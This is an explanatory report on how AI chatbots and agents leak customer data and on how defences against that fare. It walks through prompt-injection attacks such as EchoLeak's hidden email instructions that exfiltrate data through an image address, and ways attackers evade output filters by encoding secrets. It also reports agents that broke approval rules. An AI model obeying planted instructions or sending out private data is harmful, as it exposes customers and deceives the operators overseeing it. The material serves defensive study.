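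Salesforce had already fixed a similar flaw. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how researchers at Noma Labs hid instructions in the same kind of form. Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses an agent could use. According to Capsule, that fix did not cover email, which PipeLeak used.

At first Salesforce called PipeLeak's email route "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that makes a person approve the agent's actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that an agent that needs approval for every operation isn't really an agent. According to Claw Times, Salesforce then announced that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask for approval by default before sending emails. Other routes may still work, and the approval step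 relies on the employee noticing that a routine-looking email contains hundreds of customer records.

Capsule has a commercial interest in these findings. Its software checks an agent's tool calls before they run, according to Security Boulevard's *Capsule Security Emerges From Stealth to Secure AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), and Capsule announced $7 million in funding on the day it published the flaws. But Microsoft's record confirms the Copilot Studio flaw, and Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection in its product, so the existence of the flaws is better supported than Capsule's description of how serious they were.

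### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office software. It can read its user's emails and any file that the user can open. A flaw called EchoLeak let a stranger steal some of this data by sending the user one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain the attack, which worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot.
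2. Later, the user asks Copilot a question about work. The software adds the email to the context, along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential data from the context.
4. The user's app tries to load the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

The user does not have to click on anything, and Copilot's answer does not mention the email.

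Microsoft had safeguards at several of these steps. A classifier scanned incoming text for planted instructions, but the researchers had phrased theirs as a request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The app refused to load images from unapproved sites, but an approved Microsoft service could fetch them for it. A filter that looked for personal data in the answer might have caught a card number in the image's address. It would probably have missed the terms of a confidential contract, which have no fixed format.

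The researchers worked for Aim Security, a start-up that also offers its clients protection against such flaws. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, they spent about three months working out how Copilot was built and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers before the flaw became public on 11 June. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss considered five months very long for such a repair and thought it took that long partly because the problem was so new to Microsoft's teams. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

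EchoLeak was a flaw in a real product, but nobody is known to have used it against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world attack of its kind, though Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the technique as an extended version of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products".

Another flaw in the same assistant became public a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, another security vendor, describes how an attacker could have obtained emails, meeting details, files and login codes if a user clicked one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it. The attack combined a weakness specific to AI with two older kinds of web bug. Microsoft has since mitigated the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw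 Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

### Card thefts carried out with AI agents

None of these demonstrations exposed a real customer's card number. Chatbots have revealed real personal data, though. Meta's assistant, for example, gave a WhatsApp user a private person's phone number. Two large card thefts reported in late 2026 also involved AI, but the thieves used it to break into other systems.

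According to SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026), the security company found 737,793 stolen cards on an attacker's unprotected server. They came from three payment processors, which handle card payments for shops. InternetUA's *Хакер доручив ШІ-агенту шукати вразливості* (2026) reports that 400,250 of the cards had not expired and 184,965 had their security codes, though SOCRadar did not check whether the cards could still be used for purchases. The weaknesses behind the thefts included poor database passwords and working login details left exposed.

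*AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, September 2026) describes a similar case found by the security company Gambit. The thieves' agents ran on Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models.

These were large thefts of real payment data, but they provide little evidence about whether a shop's chatbot will reveal a card number to a customer. A shop could keep every card number out of its chatbot and still have them stolen if a thief's agent guessed the password to its payment database.

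### Leaks that did not come from a model's answers

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw other people's billing details because of a bug in ordinary software. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that the company kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, to avoid checking its main database for every request. ChatGPT's servers accessed Redis through a shared pool of connections.

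Each connection worked like a queue, with requests going in and responses coming out in the same order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the response, the response stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover response was the expected type of data, the server accepted it even though it belonged to someone else.

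On 20 March, OpenAI changed its server in a way that caused many more requests to be cancelled. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed the billing details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in that period. The details included names, email addresses, payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. They could appear on another subscriber's account page. Some confirmation emails, which contained the card type and last four digits, also went to the wrong people. OpenAI thinks very few subscribers' details reached someone else.

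The same bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, patched the bug, and added checks that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. It also contacted the affected subscribers.

Filtering the model's training data would not have prevented this, because the billing details were not in the weights. Filtering the model's answers would not have helped either, because the details went from the store to an account page or an email without passing through the model. Even a filter on every page would have let the conversation titles through, because they were harmless when shown to the right person. The bug never exposed full card numbers, presumably because this part of the software handled only the last four digits.

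The October 2026 leak at 302.ai, a service that gives people and companies access to models from several providers, including ChatGPT and Claude, came from online storage that anyone could open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found 17.6 million of the service's files there. More than 144,000 were chat logs, some with users' dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. The logs included conversations between a sex doll manufacturer's customers and its support chatbot.

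Real people's data was therefore open to strangers, although Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied it. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers thought someone had probably left the storage open by accident. Tech Times UK does not mention card numbers.

Users had probably typed these personal details themselves, and 302.ai's software had saved them. Filtering the model's training data or its answers would not have kept the details in users' messages out of the logs. Masking personal data before saving the logs could have reduced the harm, but only for text, and images, videos and audio made up about 98% of the exposed data by size.

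Other chatbot services have exposed users' conversations in similar ways. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes how a badly configured database at the app Chat & Ask AI gave a security researcher access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. In July 2026, conversations that Claude users had shared through public links turned up in search engines, according to International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (2026). Some contained access keys and résumés. Both exposures could have happened without any fault in the models' responses.

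### The limits of case reports

A demonstration like EchoLeak proves that a product companies already use can fail even with several safeguards in place. A simulation can't prove this, because the real product might block the attack. Case reports can also reveal weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss, such as an approved image service that passes data to an attacker.

These cases can't show how common such failures are, because researchers choose which products to attack and have little reason to publish an attack that failed. Someone who tests fifty agents and writes about the one that leaked produces much the same report as someone who tests only one and finds a leak. Microsoft's products may appear so often in these cases partly because many companies use them, which makes a flaw in them more newsworthy.

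The agents in these demonstrations are often replicas. In 2025 the security company Zenity copied a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, then sent the copy an email that made it reveal customer records. Mitchell's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (2025) reports that Microsoft patched the problem. The test was convincing evidence about Copilot Studio, but McKinsey's own agent may have had different permissions or extra checks. Office 365 for IT Pros, in *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), calls Zenity's report sobering, though it admits it is instinctively suspicious of security researchers because so many exaggerate.

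Companies also differ in what they disclose. Microsoft published an official vulnerability record for ShareLeak, a step Capsule called "highly unusual" for a prompt injection flaw in a platform for building agents. Salesforce had not published one for PipeLeak when Capsule announced it. Counting official records would make Microsoft's product look worse than Salesforce's just because Microsoft was more open. The severity scores in these records rate how bad a flaw is, not how often anyone exploits it.

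Lists of incidents can also overstate harm. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, counts Capsule's findings as an incident in which harm occurred. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation, which treats the data extracted during Capsule's tests as real damage. Anyone who adds up such entries will mix researchers' experiments with thefts from real customers.

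The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. In the PipeLeak test, the employee could not have noticed the theft, and EchoLeak was designed to hide its source. To find such a theft, a company would have to search its logs for unusual lookups and outgoing messages, and it might not have kept those logs long enough. OpenAI could report a figure of 1.2% in 2023 because it had records of which subscribers were active and what its servers had sent.

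A better estimate of how common a flaw is requires testing many systems in the same way. The researcher who found the Chat & Ask AI leak scanned 200 iPhone apps for the same fault, an open database. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that 103 of them had it. That figure applies to apps in general only if the 200 were typical. A similar survey of customer service agents would need the companies' permission, because it would mean trying to extract real customers' data, and the companies that agreed would probably be more careful than the rest.

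## Trials of defences in running systems

A shop can protect its support chatbot with rules and training, but these work only if the model makes the right decision about each request. Restrictions in the database still work when someone has fooled the model.

### Written rules

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the system prompt to keep customers' data confidential. *SwarmLeak* (2026) tested five models with such an instruction against attacks by other AI agents. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning leaked at least one protected detail in 99.4% of its runs against a single attacker, while GLM 5.2 did so in one of 168 runs. Muse Glimmer 30B did not leak in 336 runs, though its true leak rate could still be about 1%.

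All five models retrieved protected data more often than they disclosed it. GLM 5.2 retrieved it in 64.3% of runs against a single attacker, so in most runs the data's privacy depended only on whether the model then chose to disclose it. Once the data is in the model's context, the attacker can try again to extract it with each further message.

Rules that require approval can also fail. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), researchers told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. The models allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes another failure, in which agents stop following a policy given at the start of a session as query results fill the context.

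Stricter wording tends to make an agent less useful. In *CredLeakBench* (2026), cautious wording in the user's request generally reduced leaks of login details, but the agents also refused more legitimate tasks. In *GapLeak* (2026), agents that fill in web forms completed a larger share of tasks within the rules, but a smaller share overall, when instructed to use no more data than necessary.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

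In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by source, so that a stranger's text would not override the developer's rules. OpenAI's current version ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results. The model should ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. The shop's rule about card numbers should therefore override a customer's request, which should in turn override a command hidden in an email.

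*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to resist messages meant to make it break a rule. Each exercise had a rule that a simple program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote such messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward only when its reply kept the rule.

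A model could score well on such exercises by refusing whenever someone mentions a password. The researchers therefore added exercises in which the password was not secret and refusing counted as a mistake. When they left these out, the model's average score on tests for needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

They then hired 127 people to attack the models. Each attacker who succeeded got a share of a bounty, usually $510.

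| Model | Attackers' success rate per task | Success rate per attempt | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| After the training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| After the training, with a monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each reply for broken rules. Some of the 19 kinds of task involved rules about matters such as formatting, so these figures aren't leak rates. The training barely changed scores on science and mathematics questions, but it made the model's answers somewhat less appealing. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday requests fell from 71% to 66%.

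Ranking instructions by priority helps only when two of them conflict. In the office tests where agents sent confidential details to the wrong colleague, nobody had told the agents to break a rule, so there were no conflicting instructions to rank.

Test results like these can also mislead, because real attackers adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Human testers or software revised each attack according to its results and tried again. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

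Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist planted instructions. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96% of the time. Two other defences change the prompt, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request. The attack success rate against them rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones.

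These attackers had generous computing budgets and detailed feedback, so the rates show that someone can break the defences but don't measure how often a shop's customers would. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier research on image recognition, training gave real protection only when the attacks kept adapting to the model during training. OpenAI's exercises used attacks that adapted in this way, but when the OpenAI researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacking model's success rate still climbed steadily. The monitor slowed the climb but didn't stop it.

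### Two contests with filters

An input filter checks incoming text for attacks before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply for secrets. Either can be a program that matches strings or a second model that classifies the text.

A contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine learning security, tested filters and written rules together. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues describe in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) how teams protected a six-character secret in the system prompts of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Each team could give the chatbot instructions and edit its output with a program and a second model. The organisers accepted the 44 of 72 submitted defences that left the chatbot useful for ordinary questions.

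Other teams then attacked these defences in 137,063 chats. Only 4% of the chats produced the secret, but every defence failed at least once. The defenders had an advantage over a real shop because they knew exactly which short string to protect. Attackers typically got past the filters by having the model describe the secret or write it in another form. Some also used a filter to check their guesses, since the chatbot could respond differently when a reply contained the real secret.

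Attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. The attacker sent four or more messages in 15% of the successful chats, compared with about 6% of the others. A filter that judges each message separately can miss an attack whose individual messages all look harmless.

The three winning defences all put fake secrets in the prompt to mislead attackers. Attackers could still collect the fakes and tell the model to ignore them, so the fakes mainly slowed the attacks.

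The security company Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. The game shows what combining defences can add. In late 2024, Lakera randomly assigned players to different models and chatbot tasks and varied the order of the defences. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses the resulting 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

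Players faced a string filter, a second model that looked for malicious behaviour, and a detailed written rule, first separately and then all at once. Everyone who reached the combination had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat all three together, depending on the chatbot's task. The defences caught different attacks. When the researchers tried players' final prompts against each defence, only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by all three.

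The researchers also simulated ending a conversation once the combined defence flagged three messages. This would have stopped 75% of the attacks the filters missed, because many attackers set off the filters several times before they found an attack that worked.

Innocent customers set off filters too. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, independently of each other, about one in 1,000 conversations of 20 messages would get at least three flags. At 5%, about one in 13 would. A shop would also need to count flags per account, since an attacker can start a new conversation.

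In the same study, the detailed written rule had a drawback that a count of refusals would have missed. It made the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions noticeably shorter and changed their content, even when the chatbot didn't refuse.

Filters that look for attacks can be fooled, like other models. Nasr and colleagues used the detectors' own scores to guide their attack, and got past three commercial or open detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. Many of the planted texts looked like ordinary company procedures, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of real email. The researchers still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

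### Why an output filter can't catch every form of a number

A string filter searches for a number in a particular form, but a model can output the same number in many other forms, and may do so even without an attacker. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that made a model choose a different token whenever the next one would have completed a ten-token sequence on a list taken from its training data.

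The filter worked as intended, but the models still produced near copies of memorised text. They changed a token, for example by altering the spacing or punctuation, and then continued with the original. Many of the clearest failures were lists of numbers.

Changing one digit of a card number would not protect it much. In each of the 16 positions, exactly one replacement digit would make the altered number pass the Luhn check. Someone who knows that one digit is wrong therefore has only 16 candidates for the real number.

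A user can also deliberately ask for a different form. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove that a filter which checks only the output can't block every version of a forbidden text:

1. The user gives the model a reversible code that turns one text into another.
2. The model writes the forbidden text in that code, and the user decodes it.
3. For any harmless-looking text, there is some code that turns a forbidden text into it.
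4. The filter doesn't know which codes the user knows, so it can't tell whether a harmless-looking text carries a forbidden one.
5. To be certain of blocking every forbidden text, it would have to block everything.

Restricting the model to a few approved answers only slows such a leak. With two possible answers, such as yes and no, each reply can reveal one bit. Someone who knows a card's eight-digit prefix can then find the full number with 24 replies, because ten million numbers are possible and 24 replies can distinguish about 16.8 million (2²⁴).

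The proof assumes that the model applies the code correctly, which models in 2023 often failed to do. It also covers only filters that check nothing but the output. A filter that also checks the user's messages might detect a request for a code, and a limit on suspicious messages could end the conversation before the twenty-fourth reply. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They conclude that developers should treat leaks as a security problem and control who can access the data.

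The proof doesn't show how common such attacks are. A chatbot that includes the wrong customer's record by mistake, or complies when someone just asks for a card number, normally writes the number as 16 digits, which even a simple filter can find. An output filter is therefore worth having, as long as the shop doesn't assume it catches everything.

The same filter would protect card numbers much better if it were placed between the database and the model. Card numbers in customer records are normally in a standard format, and at that point no user has been able to ask the model to change it. If the filter masks a number there, the model has no digits to encode. The filter could still miss a number that an employee had spelled out in a note.

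### Access checks

A shop can prevent most leaks to other customers by restricting every lookup to the records of the person who logged in. The shop's ordinary software keeps track of who that is, and the lookup tool adds their identity to each query without involving the model. When the model looks up reservation 24, the database returns it only if it belongs to that customer. Tenable's travel agent lacked this check.

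Companies can easily leave this check out, because it is simpler to give an agent one database account with broad access. *Data Agents Under Attack* gives the example of a user who asks for a description of every tax table with sample rows. The agent opens restricted tables through its shared account and returns taxpayers' personal records, which the user could not have opened directly.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested how well limits enforced outside the model hold when planted instructions have fooled it. seL4 is a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, researchers gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini only the functions each task required. The fooled model attempted 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel refused all of them.

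Letting the model decide when to use powerful tools works much worse. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), four models made this decision themselves, and carefully written attacks succeeded on average about 91% of the time with one agent design and 79% with the other.

The seL4 researchers took each list of functions from AgentDojo's own solutions. A real company would have to work out in advance which functions its agents need, and if it allows too few, some legitimate tasks will fail. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that its system of outside checks reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in interactive tests.

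Ordinary software can also enforce some written rules. In one test, *CredLeakBench* instructed agents to enter a user's stored data only on a website whose address exactly matched the account's official one. A program can compare the two addresses without using a model.

Access checks don't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. In the PipeLeak test, for example, planted instructions made an agent email out customer records.

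### Separating plans from untrusted text

CaMeL, a design from 2025, addresses this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a customer's enquiry and send the summary to a manager. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, the system would work like this:

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program that fetches the enquiry, summarises it and sends the summary.
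2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs the summary, a second model reads the enquiry. This model has no tools and can only return text.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It can refuse to send private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

A command hidden in the enquiry might spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program because the planning model never receives the command.

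This protection can fail when agents work in teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

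The researchers fixed this by making agents pass data through a separate channel that the planning model can't read. The table shows attack success rates on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model and setup.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | With the separate channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
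| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and better ones might have worked. This matters less for judging CaMeL, because an attack can't add a step to the program, however it is worded, if the planner never reads it. The tests didn't use the data restrictions in step 4, so they provide little evidence about attacks that change the data but not the plan.

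CaMeL also made the agents less capable. On a second set of professional tasks, the share they completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planner has to write the whole program before it has information about what the data looks like.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that separating the two models stops untrusted text from planting tool calls, but not from planting values that a plan uses. For example, if the plan is to reply to whatever address an email contains, the attacker can supply the address. Refusals can also leak information if an attacker sees the details of the blocked request. In the paper's example, showing only the name of the blocked tool avoids this.

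CaMeL is built on the assumption that the user can be trusted, which makes it less useful for a shop. If a customer asks for someone else's card number, the planner may write a program that fetches it, so the shop still needs an access check to block such requests.

A company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions, as Salesforce now does by default before its agents send email. The approval screen has to show the actual recipient and contents. If it shows only the model's summary, a manipulated model could describe a leak as a routine message. Approval also takes time, and an employee who has approved a hundred harmless emails today may not read the next one carefully.

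### Keeping the card number away from the model

A shop can charge a saved card without storing its number. When a customer saves a card, the card network can issue a payment token, which the shop stores instead of the number. The network keeps the link between the two in its own protected database. For a later payment, the shop sends the token to the network, which checks that the shop is allowed to use it, looks up the card number and requests the bank's approval. An attacker who tricks the shop's chatbot can't get the card number from it, because the number isn't in the shop's records.

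In 2025 card networks and AI companies extended this approach to agents that shop for people. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced that April, give agents tokens with limits the cardholder controls. In September, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced a system in which ChatGPT gives a shop a token that works only at that shop and only up to a set amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, adds digitally signed records of what the customer authorised.

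The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, gives shops another reason to keep card numbers away from a chatbot. It applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card numbers. The business must make stored numbers unreadable, for example with encryption, and give access only to the people and systems that need them. It must not keep the security code after the bank has authorised a payment, even in encrypted form. If a chatbot receives full card numbers, its servers and conversation logs also fall under these rules.

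The standard lets most employees see no more than the prefix and last four digits of a card number. For a 16-digit card with an eight-digit prefix, this hides four digits, and only 1,000 of their 10,000 possible combinations pass the Luhn check. A chatbot should therefore show only the last four digits.

If a stolen token works at one shop for up to $200, a thief who manages to use it there could still spend that much, perhaps on gift cards. Many systems also require a fresh code for each payment, and on those systems a token copied from a chat isn't enough. The bank or network can cancel the token without replacing the card.

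An attacker may not need to steal the token, because a planted product description could cause a shopping agent to buy the wrong item from an approved shop. The payment would go through because the agent, the shop and the amount would be within the limits. A signed record of the customer's request might help settle a dispute, but it would prevent the purchase only if the request was specific enough to exclude that item.

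### One request through every layer

Suppose a man logs in to his own account at the shop and asks the support chatbot for the card number on a woman's order, saying he is her husband and needs it for a refund. The table describes each layer as if it were the shop's only defence.

| Layer | What happens | Does it depend on the model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The model refuses if it follows the rule despite his story | Yes |
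| Training to rank instructions | A refusal becomes more likely, because the shop's rule outranks his request | Yes |
| Input filter | The request probably passes, since it looks like an ordinary question | Not the chatbot's, but often a second model's |
| Output filter | It masks the number if the model writes it as 16 digits | Partly, because the model chooses how to write the number |
| CaMeL | The planner may fetch the order, because the request comes from the user | Yes, for a request like this |
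| Access check | The database refuses, because the order isn't his | No |
| Human approval | An employee can stop the disclosure | No, it depends on the employee's |
| Payment token | The order contains no card number | No |

The payment token protects only the card number. Without an access check, the man could still get the woman's address and a list of what she bought. If he has her password, he passes the access check and can see the order, but the token still hides her card number.
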